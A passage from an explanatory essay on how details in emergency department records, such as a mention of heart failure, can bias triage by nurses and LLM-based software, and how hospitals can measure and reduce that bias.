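The third step resembles ExpertTest, with the detail in place of the doctor's decision. If the outcome is equally common with and without the detail but the ratings differ, the detail is misleading. A detail does the most harm when it indicates a higher risk but leads reviewers or software to lower the urgency. Reviewers or software can also give too much weight to an informative detail, so the size of the differences in outcomes and ratings matters as well as their direction.

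The choice of outcome can reverse a study's conclusion. If Ly and colleagues had counted only clots diagnosed in the emergency department, patients whose entry mentioned heart failure would have appeared to have about a third of the others' risk, and testing them less would have seemed justified. But these patients were diagnosed less often at least partly because doctors looked for clots in them less often. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn the doctors' mistake, so its predictions would agree with their judgment.

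A detail can also be useful for one decision and misleading for another. Ly and colleagues did not examine whether the mention of heart failure predicted that it was causing the breathlessness. If it did, that would justify ordering more blood tests for heart failure, but not checking less often for clots.

A single hospital will seldom have enough patients to study a rare outcome. Over eight years, the 104 veterans' facilities averaged only 42 visits each in which the entry mentioned heart failure. At a rate of about 1 per cent, that is less than one clot per facility. Even with all the facilities combined, the confidence interval was wide. Hospitals would have to pool their data or study a more common outcome.

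The software's reaction to a detail is easier to measure than a nurse's, because a hospital can run the same record with and without the detail. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) does this with 32 patient characteristics, each in a positive and a negative version. Nurses remember a patient they have just rated, so a hospital would have to show past cases to different nurses and hide the detail from a random half of them.

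If a detail is uninformative, the hospital can remove it from the software's inputs even if nurses still see it. The software loses nothing useful, and the detail can then mislead only the nurse. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the software still missed 20 of the 100 ill patients but no longer missed labelled patients more often than others. The number of ill patients missed by both the nurse and the software would fall from eight to four, although neither had become more accurate overall.
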